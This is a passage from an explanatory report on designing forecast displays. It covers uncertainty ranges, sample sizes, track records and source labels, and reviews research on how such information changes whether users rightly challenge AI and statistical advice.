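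The most common mistake was to look at how high the band was on the chart instead of how wide it was. Suppose the planner's chart shows a band from 180 to 220 in the week before Christmas and one from 60 to 140 in January. January's forecast is more uncertain because its band is twice as wide. Someone who looks for the highest peak will choose Christmas and spend her time checking the wrong week. The explanatory note did not stop participants from making this mistake.

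Rollwagen and colleagues point out that people in earlier studies could read prediction intervals without an explanation. The results may differ because of the layout, since this chart rose and fell from day to day, or because of the users. It is too early to conclude that nobody can read a shaded band.

Even people who broadly understood the band did not always know what to do about it. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another's answer was to schedule spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict.

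The band also made participants less confident in their decisions, with average confidence falling from 5.00 out of 7 with the lines alone to 3.94 with the band, a significant drop. Adding past performance raised the average to 4.44, which was not significantly different from either of the other versions. With only 16 people, the study could easily have missed a partial recovery. Everyone also saw the past-performance version last, so practice might explain some of the increase.

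Someone who learns that a forecast is uncertain should be less sure of a plan based on it, so lower confidence isn't necessarily bad. In this study, participants' confidence was not significantly related to how well they answered the questions. The researchers also drew the prediction intervals by hand to suit the tasks, so there was no real forecasting record to show whether participants' doubts were warranted.

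### Which form for which user

None of these studies compared all five forms on one task while counting both warranted and needless challenges. None tested how the best form depends on the time available. The following choices are therefore reasonable inferences that a team should test with its own users.

A planner who has to review 400 forecasts by noon can't consider the range for each one. She needs a short flag on the few most worth checking, with the range one click away. The flag should show its rule, such as "80% range wider than 40 units", because "low confidence" means different things to different people. Flags should also be rare, because if the system flags 200 forecasts and she has time for only 20, she has to guess which ones to check.

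If she has a few minutes for each forecast, the single figure with its range remains the best default, and it reduces trust less than a verbal caution does. Stating the chance as a frequency may help. Rollwagen and colleagues cite an experiment on skin cancer screening in which people relied on an AI system more appropriately when it expressed its uncertainty that way.

A shaded band suits analysts who read such charts every day and need to compare many weeks. For other readers, the chart should print the band's width in units for each week and include a worked example of a low, wide band beside a high, narrow one. Training is a good time to introduce the band. One participant in the nursing study thought the uncertainty display would be most useful to new planners, and another saw little use in it for experienced ones. These were only individual opinions.

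People may spend only a few seconds on a statistic in a news article, but they can take in "3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)" in that time. A written warning that the figure could be higher or lower takes longer to read and is less informative. Such a warning is still useful when nobody can calculate a range, but it should include the specific reason for doubt.

Any extra text also takes attention away from the evidence users need for checking. In another part of the nursing study, participants reviewed AI suggestions for changing a shift plan, with and without short explanations. The explanations reduced the typical share of viewing time spent on the plan itself from 71% to 64%, but did not change how many suggestions participants accepted.

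For a planner with a minute or two, the display could read:

> We forecast sales of 100 units next week. In a week like this, we expect sales between 85 and 115 about 8 times in 10. If you know of something unusual, such as a local event, you can enter your own figure.

This phrasing avoids the word "confidence" and states exactly what has an 80% chance of happening. The last sentence also gives her something to do with the uncertainty by asking whether she knows something the system may not.

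## Stating how much data lies behind the number

A forecast for "a week like this" could rest on 104 similar weeks or on four. A display can show the planner which by including a count, such as "based on 104 weeks of sales". This count is called the sample size, written *n*. It is easy to add, and it should help users challenge the right forecasts, because a forecast based on little data deserves more checking. This only works if users know what the count means and if it counts the right things.

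### What the count tells a user

Sample size shows how far chance alone is likely to have moved an average. If weekly sales have a standard deviation of *s*, the average of *n* weeks has a standard error of

$$\text{standard error} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The standard error is the typical distance between a sample's average and the true average. If one week's sales don't affect the next and the standard deviation is 12 units, 25 weeks of sales give a standard error of 2.4 units and 100 weeks give 1.2. Halving the standard error takes four times the data, and cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times.

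The number of weeks matters much less for a forecast of next week's sales, though, because extra weeks hardly narrow a prediction interval. The forecast typically misses by about 12 units whether it uses 25 weeks of data or 100, so the planner has almost no extra reason to accept one labelled "based on 100 weeks", even though it sounds far more solid.

The count also does not show whether the records come from the right shops, or whether customers still behave as they did when the firm collected the data. More data of the same kind will not fix either problem.

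### 17 of 20 and 850 of 1,000

The count is more useful beside a success rate. Suppose the planner can choose between two methods for predicting whether a product will sell out before the next delivery. One was right in 17 of 20 test cases and the other in 850 of 1,000. Both were right 85% of the time, so a display that shows only "85% accurate" makes them look equally good.

The Wilson method, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, turns each record into a range of plausible long-run accuracies:

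$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here *p* is the share of cases the method got right, *n* is the number of cases, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% range. For 17 right out of 20 cases, the top of the fraction is 0.946 ± 0.184 and the bottom is 1.192, which gives a range of about 64% to 95%. For 850 right out of 1,000, the range is about 83% to 87%.

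A simpler formula for the range is the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For 17 out of 20, it gives 69% to 101%, but a share can't exceed 100%. For 20 out of 20, it gives 100% to 100%, as if the method could never fail. Wilson's range for 20 out of 20 is 84% to 100%.

If the planner's own predictions are right 80% of the time over many cases, she has good reason to defer to the method tested on 1,000 cases. The method tested on 20 could be much better or much worse than she is, so her manager can't fairly use its 85% accuracy to overrule her.

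### Whether people use the count

People often fail to see why sample size matters. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman describe asking 95 students about two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15. For a year, each hospital recorded the days on which more than 60% of the babies were boys, and the students had to say which hospital recorded more such days. The small hospital should record more, because the percentage of boys varies more in small samples. If boys and girls are equally likely, it should have about 55 such days and the large one about 25. Only 21 students chose the small hospital, while 21 chose the large one and 53 said the two would record about the same number.

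A display puts the sample size next to the number, so users don't have to notice its importance in a story. Obrecht, Chapman and Gelman tested something closer to a display in *Intuitive t tests* (2007). Students saw the average rating, number of raters and spread of ratings for pairs of products, then judged how confident they were that one product was better. The experimenters varied all three by amounts that should have affected confidence equally, but students gave most weight to the average, less to the number of raters and very little to the spread.

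Shoppers can also misuse the count. Powell and colleagues (2017) asked people to choose between products that differed in average score and number of reviews, and found that they often preferred the more-reviewed product even when its score was lower. *The Love of Large Numbers Revisited* (Heck, Seiling and Bröder, 2020) illustrates the problem with two phone cases. One averages 3.1 stars from 150 reviews and the other 3.4 from 25, while the average for all phone cases is about 3.7. The 150 reviews make it fairly certain that the first case is worse than most. The second case also has a low score, but with only 25 reviews its true quality could easily be closer to normal, so the larger count is a reason to avoid the first case.

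Heck and colleagues found the same preference among 244 people, using pairs of products whose scores differed by up to 1.8 stars. People chose faster and more confidently when the product with more reviews also had the higher score. They add that following the crowd can be sensible when other buyers know something you don't. That makes it risky to apply the result to forecasts. The number of reviews shows how many people chose a product, but the number of sales records behind a forecast doesn't show that anyone endorsed it. Still, if users treat a large count as a general sign of quality, stating one will make them less likely to challenge a forecast, even a bad one.

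### Whether a larger count reduces overrides

No published experiment appears to have varied the stated number of past cases behind a forecast and then counted how often users overrode it. The closest experiments varied the number of people behind a piece of advice.

In Fernandez-Duque's *Lay statistics and advice taking* (2019), 172 people guessed the ages of strangers from photographs. Everyone then saw the same advice, supposedly from either one other participant or the average of three, and could revise their guesses. The average weight of advice was 0.35 for one adviser and 0.43 for three. When other participants estimated facts about the world, the figures were 0.42 and 0.50.

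If everyone is equally good at guessing and makes independent errors, each person's estimate deserves the same weight. Someone with one adviser should then give the advice a weight of 0.5, and someone with three should give it 0.75. The weight people actually gave to advice rose by 0.08, about a third of that 0.25 increase.

Teaching users about sample size may not help much. Fernandez-Duque also gave people a ten-question test. On one question, 86% correctly said that the average of three people's temperature forecasts would probably be closer than one person's. Only 41% could apply the idea when they had guessed a tree's height as 150 feet and three friends' guesses averaged 190 (the best answer is 180). People who scored higher on the test overall were no more sensitive to the number of advisers. The four studies in *Are We Wise About the Wisdom of Crowds?* (2009) found a similar gap.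 Participants rated larger groups as more accurate, but group size had only a modest effect on how far they followed a group's advice.

Other researchers have varied the amount of data directly but measured preferences instead of overrides. Waggoner, Kennedy and colleagues (2019), in *Big Data and Trust in Public Policy Automation*, asked 661 Americans to choose between pairs of algorithms that would help judges sentence offenders. The descriptions omitted accuracy but varied several other features, including the number of past defendants in the training data, from 1,000 to 1,000,000. People favoured algorithms with more data, and they most often ranked the amount of training data as the most important feature.

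That preference was weaker in a later task, where 231 of the participants had 15 seconds to click on whichever features they wanted to see. Most seemed to click at random or in the order the features appeared. So people may favour a big number when a display shows it to them, but not care enough to look for it.

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports that people in an earlier experiment, from Kennedy, Waggoner and Ward's *Trust in Public Policy Algorithms* (2018), paid a lot of attention to the size of the training data and less to its relevance. This result is more worrying, because a planner who did the same would be reassured by a million records from city supermarkets when ordering for a village shop.

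Participants in some experiments learn how much data lies behind the advice, but the amount doesn't vary. In *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, people counting crowds in photographs received advice from "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or from "the average of 5000 other people". That design compares algorithms with crowds, but it can't show whether people would have been less persuaded by an algorithm trained on 50 images. The count probably has a modest effect on overrides, given the results for groups of advisers, but the size of that effect is unknown for forecasts.

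### A quarter of a million answers, and the wrong result

A large sample can make a wrong number hard to challenge. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley et al., 2021) examined three surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. One, run by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group with Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey collected about 75,000 every two weeks, and a survey by Axios and the polling firm Ipsos collected about 1,000 per wave.

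In May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults with at least one vaccine dose by 17 percentage points, and the Census survey by 14, compared with figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The smaller Axios–Ipsos survey was reliable. Its researchers had focused on recruiting a panel that resembled the population, while the two larger surveys reached people who were more likely than average to be vaccinated. The Census Bureau adjusted its results for education and race, but this did not remove the error.

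More responses could not correct this, because they came from the same unrepresentative mix of people, but they did shrink the stated uncertainty. The usual margin of error for a random sample of 250,000 is about 0.2 percentage points, and the true error was more than 80 times that. Bradley and colleagues calculate that the Facebook survey's estimate could be no more accurate than one from a random sample of ten people. The standard error can be used to check this comparison, since an estimate of a share near 50% from ten people is typically off by about 16 points.

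Suppose a county health officer had doubted the Facebook figure because her clinics had given far fewer doses than it implied. A defender of the survey could have cited its 250,000 responses and tiny margin of error. She would still have been right to challenge the figure, and her best evidence would have been her clinic records, which had nothing to do with sample size. Bradley and colleagues studied the surveys' accuracy, not how readers reacted, so it is unclear how many people the large samples discouraged from objecting. But a display that prints "n = 250,000" without saying who answered gives people a misleading reason to dismiss a warranted challenge like hers.

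### Stating how often a method has been right

A track record is more informative to users than the amount of training data, because it describes results. People also seem to respond to such information. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 129 data sets and found that people moved 39% of the way towards advice on average. The strongest predictor of how far they moved was information about the adviser that suggested how good the advice might be.

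Some evidence suggests that telling users a system's true accuracy leads them to challenge it when they should. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), people tried to tell lies from truth in game show transcripts, with advice from an AI system. When the system was poor and they weren't told so, they did worse than they would have done alone. Telling them its accuracy brought their performance back to its usual level. Good advice helped whether or not they were told how accurate it was, so disclosure helped mainly by stopping people from following bad advice.

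Stated accuracy also changes behaviour when the predictions are identical. Yin and colleagues asked 1,994 people to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see a date again. Participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and could then change their answer. They all saw the same model predictions for the same 40 cases, but some read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on "a large data set", while others read nothing about its accuracy.

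People who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate adopted its answer more often than the others did. Halfway through, everyone learned that the model had been right in 80% of the first 20 cases. After that, the stated accuracy explained only 1.4% of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer, down from about 6%.

Whether people were right to shift their attention to the new record depends on what they had read before. A record of 16 out of 20 has a Wilson range of 58% to 92%, so it is good evidence against a claimed accuracy of 95% but compatible with claims of 60%, 70% or 90%. Someone who had read "90% on a large data set" had little reason to discard that figure after 20 cases, unless they suspected that the earlier data came from a different sort of person. Participants couldn't easily judge how much weight to give the earlier figure, because they were told only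 that the data set was large, not that the researchers had used 500 people.

An exploratory analysis suggests that participants compared the model's performance with their own. They tended to follow it more after learning that it had outperformed them, unless it had fallen well short of its stated accuracy. A planner's display could make that comparison fairer by showing how well her overrides have performed and how well the unchanged forecasts would have.

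In *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) gave 1,224 people the same dating task but added a confidence score to each prediction. The model's stated accuracy was 60% or 90%, its confidence scores were low (0.5 to 0.8) or high (0.8 to 1), and it got 11 or 19 of the first 20 cases right.

High confidence scores made people believe the predictions more but did not reliably make them follow the model. For example, among people whose model got 11 right, those who saw high scores initially rated the predictions 7.2 percentage points more likely to be correct. In the same groups, a stated accuracy of 90% instead of 60% raised the rate at which people switched to the model's answer by 5.5 percentage points. After people saw the results of the first 20 cases, the model's record on those cases affected switching about four times as strongly as the stated accuracy did, and the confidence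 scores had no detectable effect on switching.

Rechkemmer and Yin warn that people relied too heavily on only 20 cases. That criticism is partly unfair, because the two records were extreme. The Wilson range for 11 out of 20 is 34% to 74%, and for 19 out of 20 it is 76% to 99%. A person who saw 11 out of 20 had good grounds to reject a claimed accuracy of 90%. With less extreme records, such as 15 and 17 out of 20, people who behaved the same way would mostly be responding to chance.

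The record misled people here, though, because the researchers had chosen the cases to produce it. In the second half, the model was right 80% of the time for everyone, while participants' own first answers were right 62.8% of the time, so when the two disagreed, the model was right more often than not. The people who had seen it get only 11 right overrode it more, and most of those extra overrides were probably needless. A firm could create the same problem by testing a system in an unusually difficult month.

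The evidence so far doesn't show whether a track record works better as one figure or as a range. In August 2026, Nguyen (2026) registered an experiment on this question, *Ambiguous Reliability and the Weight of Advice*, in which 300 people will estimate the calories in photographed meals. Some will read that an AI system was accurate in 80 of 100 cases, others that it was accurate in 65 to 95 of 100 and that no more precise figure is available, and a smaller group will read nothing about accuracy. Nguyen predicts that the range will reduce reliance among people who dislike unknown odds and increase it among people who like them. The trial is due to run until 31 December 2026, and Nguyen has not reported results.

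Nguyen's range of "65 to 95" is wider than the one that 100 test cases would produce by chance. For 80 correct out of 100, the Wilson range is 71% to 87%. Comparing "80" with "65 to 95" therefore provides little evidence about the narrower ranges that most well-tested systems would show.

### Count the cases that resemble this one

A retail chain with 300 shops and two years of records has 31,200 weekly sales figures for a product. If the planner is ordering for a promotion in a coastal shop, perhaps nine of those figures come from promotions in similar places. The display should give the sample size as nine. The larger number is accurate, but it describes the firm's whole database, and the studies of preferences suggest that it would reassure users anyway.

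Someone has to decide which past promotions count as similar, and the display should state the rule they used, as in "9 past promotions in coastal shops". The planner can then object to the rule, perhaps because two of those promotions took place during a heatwave.

Cases that share a cause also count for less than they seem to. If the chain ran ten promotions, each in 50 shops, it has 500 results, but rain in one of those weeks would have hurt sales in many shops at once. A standard correction for groups of equal size gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent cases that would be equally informative:

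$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

In this formula, *m* is the number of cases in each group and *ρ* is the correlation between cases in the same group. With 50 shops a week and a correlation of 0.2, the 500 results give about as much information as 46 independent ones. Printing "based on 500 results" would overstate the evidence more than tenfold.

### Turn the count into a range

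People give the number of cases too little weight or misuse it, so it is better for the system to calculate the range for them. For a success rate, the display can show the record with its Wilson range: "Right in 17 of 20 similar cases. With so few cases, its long-run accuracy could be anywhere from about 64% to 95%."

The range on a sales forecast for next week can account for a small sample. Suppose the system forecasts 100 units from the average of past weeks, and their standard deviation is 12. With 104 weeks of data, an 80% range runs from about 84 to 116. With only four, it should run from about 78 to 122, because four weeks give poor estimates of both the average and the spread. The planner can use the wider range without knowing why it is wider. The system should still show "only 4 similar weeks" beside it, so that she can see why the range is wide and whether waiting for more data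 would narrow it.

This calculation covers only the uncertainty from having few cases. It would have given the Facebook survey a range of less than half a percentage point. The firm still needs to check its ranges against actual sales. A note on which shops or people the data leave out helps a user in the health officer's position more than any formula based on *n*.

### Set a minimum

A figure based on too few cases does more harm than good. The US National Center for Health Statistics withholds a percentage if either the sample or the effective sample is smaller than 30 (*Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, 2017). It also withholds any percentage with a 95% range at least 30 percentage points wide, and publishes those with a range no wider than 5 points. Between those limits, it withholds a percentage if the range is wider than 130% of the percentage itself. For example, an estimate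 of 5% with a range of 2% to 10% would be withheld, because the range is 8 points wide, which is 160% of 5.

Under this rule, a firm would not display an accuracy of 85% based on 17 correct predictions out of 20. It could display 26 out of 30 but not 15 out of 30, because the agency's method, which is slightly more cautious than Wilson's, gives the latter a range about 37 points wide. Using both a minimum count and a maximum width is better than using either alone, since the number of cases needed depends on the result.

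The agency wrote its rule for health surveys, so a firm that forecasts unit sales needs its own limits. For example, an 80% range based on ranked past errors needs at least four errors. Ten similar weeks would be a more sensible minimum for a weekly display, though the right number depends on how much a bad order costs.

When there are too few cases to meet the minimum, the planner still has to order something, so the display could list the cases it has: "Only 3 similar promotions have run, too few for a forecast. They sold 140, 165 and 210 units." She can compare those promotions with the coming one and choose a figure herself. If the system would still order automatically from the hidden forecast, the firm should show her that order instead so that she can override it.

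## Stating where the number came from

The line under the planner's forecast of 100 units could read "AI-powered forecast" or "average of this shop's last eight weeks, calculated on Monday from sales up to Saturday". The second version gives her several things to check, such as whether the shop ran out of stock in one of those weeks. The first may change how much she trusts the forecast even though it gives her nothing to check.

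A provenance label has up to five parts, and a designer can write each of them either way:

| Part | Only a reason to believe or doubt | Something to check |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what produced it | "From our AI system" | "From the demand model. No planner has changed it." |
| Data | "Based on millions of records" | "This shop's sales for the last 104 weeks", with a link to them |
| Method | "Uses advanced analytics" | "Average of the last eight weeks, plus 30% for a promotion" |
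| Date | "Updated regularly" | "Calculated Monday at 6 a.m. from sales up to Saturday" |
| Known limits | "Forecasts may be wrong" | "Does not allow for local events" |

The date is the easiest part to add, and leaving it off can do harm. On the Red River in 1997, the note "calculated before the blizzard" would have shown people that the 49-foot forecast did not yet reflect the storm. The experiments below did not vary the date, so the case for including it rests on examples like this one. There is much more evidence on the other four parts.

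### A statistical method or a human expert

In *The relative influence of advice from human experts and statistical methods on forecast adjustments*, Önkal, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) gave participants identical advice about stock prices. Those who believed the advice came from a statistical method discounted it more than those who believed it came from a human expert. The statistical label therefore led people to challenge the forecasts more, without giving them a reason to think the forecasts were wrong.

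Ten years later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, showed them the figure of 163 pounds and let them revise their guesses. The average weight of advice was 0.45 when people were told the figure came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they were told it came from other people. The pattern was the same when people forecast songs' chart positions and how attractive one person would find another. When asked to predict the result of the attraction experiment, other researchers wrongly expected people to prefer the human advice.

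In the photograph experiment, the experimenters could truthfully label the 163 pounds as either the output of an algorithm or the estimate of a group of people, because it was the average of 415 earlier guesses. A firm could likewise make its planners override more or fewer forecasts by choosing between two accurate descriptions of the same method.

Following the advice was wise here, because the person weighed 164 pounds. Mentioning an algorithm reduced needless challenges, but it might also have reduced challenges to a bad figure, since the label didn't help people tell a good figure from a bad one.

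The two results may not conflict, because the stock-price study compared a statistical method with an expert, while the photograph experiment compared an algorithm with ordinary participants. People could reasonably trust an expert more than a formula and a formula more than ordinary participants. Logg and colleagues point out that comparisons with an expert are hard to judge, because nobody knows how much weight one expert's advice deserves.

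The planner may also react differently from most participants. In Logg and colleagues' last experiment, national security professionals who made forecasts regularly relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes subject experts as often more reluctant to use algorithms. The preference for the algorithm also weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own, as a planner does. She also sees the system's mistakes every week. Logg and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people who had seen an algorithm make errors turned away from it, while forgiving their own errors more easily.

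"Sam raised this from 92 to 100 because of the school holiday" is a much more useful note on a forecast than "reviewed by our forecasting team", because the planner can check whether the holiday is next week and whether Sam has the right shop. The second note only lends the forecast the team's authority, though that could reassure planners who distrust the system. *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024) reviews earlier research which found that people tend to favour human involvement in building a model.

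### Citations that few people check

When an AI chatbot shows where an answer came from, it usually does so with a list of citations. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) asked 303 people to put ten questions of their own to a chatbot and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. For part of the group, the researchers drew the citations at random from other people's questions, so they were unrelated to the answer.

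Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust.

The second half of that conclusion is weakly supported. In the main analysis, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points, and random citations scored 0.27 points lower than relevant ones, each with a standard error of about 0.09. That leaves a gain of only about 0.13 points for random citations. The analysis also treats some 3,000 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten of them, so the true uncertainty is probably larger. It is safer to conclude that random citations lost most of the benefit, and possibly all of it.

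Participants checked citations in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%. Moving the mouse over a citation's number, which brought up a web address, counted as checking. An address can show that a page is about the wrong subject, but not whether the page supports the answer.

The chatbot wrote its answer first, and the researchers' software then searched the web for pages that matched it. Even the relevant citations were therefore not the source of the answers, though they might help a reader test them. Similarly, if a sales forecast display links to an industry report that happens to agree with the 100, the planner may assume that the model used the report. The label should distinguish what went into the forecast from supporting evidence added later.

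### Why people who check trust less

Participants in the citation experiment gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. This result doesn't support the conclusion that checking makes people trust a number less, so it doesn't give a firm that wants fewer overrides a reason to hide its sources.

Ding and colleagues randomly assigned who saw citations, but participants chose when to check them. Someone who already doubted an answer had more reason to look. In the researchers' own theory, doubt comes before checking, because trust is a willingness to stop monitoring. A strange answer could also have caused both the low trust rating and the check, or people who check may be more sceptical in general. Men, liberals and people in cities checked more often than others, so the checkers were not a random group.

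Ding and colleagues found no significant change in trust ratings on the questions that followed each check. If checking itself damaged trust, we would expect ratings to fall after someone found an irrelevant citation. With only 193 checks, the study could have missed a small drop, but the result does not support the idea that checking caused the loss of trust.

The evidence on the number of citations is stronger, because that number was assigned at random. Of the 101 people who saw five citations, 59 checked at least one during the experiment, compared with 24 of the 96 who saw a single citation. Showing more citations therefore led to more checking without raising trust any further. Part of the increase may be accidental, because a mouse is more likely to cross one of five small numbers than a single one.

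To learn how checking a source affects trust, an experimenter would have to ask a random half of the users to open the source before giving a rating, then compare their ratings with those of the other half. The experimenter should also vary whether the source supports the number. A planner who opens the sales history should become more confident in the forecast if the history fits it, but not if the history shows a week of empty shelves.

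### The full text, a few passages or an explanation

A source is only useful if people can find the relevant part. In March 2026, Irons, Cooper and colleagues compared three ways of helping people check an AI system's work. They gave 162 people a table of facts, such as where a study took place and what it found, that the system had supposedly extracted from news articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the entries were wrong, and participants had to mark each one as correct or incorrect. A third of the participants could open the full article, a third saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the entry, and the rest saw an explanation written by a language model.

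People who saw the explanations accepted 86.5% of the entries. Those with the full article accepted 71.5% and those with the passages 64.7%, when a perfect checker would have accepted about 70%. Combining these figures with each group's overall accuracy gives a rough idea of how many challenges were warranted:

| What participants could see | Wrong entries they rejected | Correct entries they rejected | Average time for a correct judgement |
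|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 46 seconds |
| Three passages | 81% | 16% | 33 seconds |
| Model's explanation | 40% | 2% | 25 seconds |

The explanations saved time and almost eliminated needless challenges, but people who relied on them missed more than half of the errors. Irons and colleagues found that this group detected significantly fewer errors than the groups given the article or the passages. This gap was not clear from overall accuracy, which was 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with the passages and 80.8% with the explanation. Those differences could be due to chance.

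If the rates in the table held elsewhere, people given explanations would make fewer total mistakes than people given the full article when less than about 18% of the entries were wrong. A team with a fairly accurate system might therefore prefer explanations, unless a missed error does much more harm than an unnecessary second look.

In this experiment, the researchers told the model to justify every entry, including the wrong ones, while participants read that a different AI would check the entry and explain whether it was correct. The model sometimes pointed out the mistake anyway. A model told to look for errors might have done better, so the result is mainly evidence against explanations that argue for a number, as many products' explanations do.

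The explanation group gave the system that had filled in the table an average trust rating of 5.4 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.3 for the passage group and 4.1 for the article group. However, participants did not rate the explanations themselves as more trustworthy than the passages or the article. A persuasive explanation may therefore raise people's opinion of the number without their noticing why.

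The best form of support also depended on the type of entry. For simple facts, such as a location, accuracy was similar in all three groups. For lists and summaries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations, and those with passages fell in between. For a sales forecast, the equivalent of a passage would be the few past weeks that affected it most. The planner could see those weeks first and click through to the whole sales history when a forecast depends on many things at once.

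### Sources and contradictions

An experiment with 308 people helps to separate the effect of sources from that of explanations. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked each participant eight difficult factual questions and showed them an AI system's answer, which was right half of the time. An answer could come with an explanation, with three links to sources, with both or with neither. The table gives the share of cases in which people submitted the same answer as the system:

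| Shown with the answer | When the system was right | When the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the system's answer, they agreed with wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Adding sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a source label should. When people saw both an explanation and sources, most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers disappeared.

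Even with sources alone, participants accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers. One reason is that 189 of the 308 never clicked on a link. When the system was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. But participants chose whether to click, so the more careful ones may have done better anyway. The sources were real and mostly accurate, which suggests that many people who opened them did not find or use the information they needed.

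Showing sources also made people more confident, even when the system was wrong. In those cases, average confidence in the final answer rose from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. That fits the higher trust in the citation experiment and the slightly higher trust with source icons in the 5,151-person comparison of displays. A link can reassure people who never open it, as well as helping others notice a problem.

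Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction. For example, the system answered "yes" when asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million, a share of roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contained a contradiction and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Kim and colleagues did not plan the contradictions, so those three questions may just have been easier to doubt.

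The result still suggests an easy way to make a method line useful by printing figures that the user can compare. Suppose the planner reads "last eight weeks averaged 98, promotion adds 30%, forecast 100". Adding 30% to 98 gives about 127, so either the promotion is missing from the forecast or the line is wrong. She can see this without opening anything. If the label had described the method as "recent sales adjusted for promotions", she could not have spotted the mistake from the label.

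### Showing a sample of the training data

A link to 31,200 sales records is hard to use, so a designer may prefer to show a few of them. Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, tested this with 430 people and a fictional system that recognised emotions in photographs of faces. Participants read that volunteers had labelled nearly 10,000 images to train the system, then saw a small sample of those images. Half of the participants saw only correct labels. The rest saw a sample in which half of the happy faces were labelled "sad" and half of the sad faces were labelled "happy".

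Participants who saw the correct labels rated the data about 3 points more credible on a scale from 1 to 7, and those who found the data more credible also trusted the system more. It made no clear difference whether a crowd worker had done the labelling or participants had labelled some images themselves.

Some participants then saw the system classify four new faces. In one version, it got both white faces right and both Black faces wrong. For people who saw this, the credibility of the training data no longer affected how competent and reliable they thought the system was, but it still affected how willing they said they were to act on the system's judgements. A reassuring sample of data may therefore keep people following a system after they have watched it fail. Chen and Sundar measured willingness with survey questions, so their results don't show whether anyone would have acted on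 the judgements.

The experimenters chose the sample, and a firm would choose its own. If it picks ten clean weeks from data that contains many bad ones, the planner will think the data is better than it is. A random selection is fairer, and showing the weeks most like the coming one is more useful still. The planner might notice that one of those weeks shows sales of 12 units because the shelf was empty from Tuesday onwards. She can then estimate how far that specific error pulled the forecast down.

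### Court-ordered warnings on a risk score

A court case has tested the last part of a label, known limits. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge may use a risk score whose method is secret. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent, according to FindLaw's copy of the opinion. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime.

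Loomis argued that he could not verify the score because the company kept its method secret. According to Midpage's summary, *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, the state replied that he had seen the scores and the itemised answers behind them, and could challenge any mistakes. If the form had recorded three earlier arrests when he had only two, he could have proved the mistake, but he could not have found out how much the third arrest added to his score or whether it should have counted at all.

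On 13 July 2016 the court ruled that judges could consider the scores if they observed certain "limitations and cautions", as quoted in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, a page by the program's maker, equivant. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) reported that the scores had to come with written warnings. These warnings cover, among other things, the secrecy of the method, how far it has been validated, and studies that question whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.

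A judge can't use most of this to check an individual score, because the warnings apply to every score about equally.

*Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations* (Engel and Grgić-Hlača, 2021) tested whether the warnings work. The 878 participants, all Americans with jury experience, looked at 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. According to Max Planck Law's summary, the warnings changed participants' estimates of the risk and their confidence, but not their decisions on whether to grant bail. Participants also became no better at identifying the defendants who reoffended.

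One possible explanation is that the estimates moved without crossing a person's threshold for refusing bail. Someone who refuses bail above a 50% risk will still refuse it after lowering their estimate from 65% to 58%. In a study that measured only estimates, the warnings would have appeared successful.

Engel and Grgić-Hlača then tried to make the warnings stronger. Plainer language made essentially no difference, even with a statement that the machine's predictions were not very accurate. Rewarding people for correct decisions and giving them feedback had a small effect that could have been due to chance. People clearly followed the advice less only when the researchers also added strong graphical warnings, and they then departed from it more when it was closer to the truth.

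These participants were not judges, and they decided on bail, whereas the court's rule concerns sentencing. Judges who read the same warnings every week may also come to ignore them. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to expect much from a general warning, even a prominent one. A warning is more likely to help if it describes the cases in which the number tends to be unreliable, so that users can check whether theirs is one of them.

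### A label for the planner's forecast

For a week without a promotion, the label under the planner's forecast could contain the following lines. The right-hand column is for the design team, which should delete any line it can't fill in a check for.

| Line on the label | What the planner can check |
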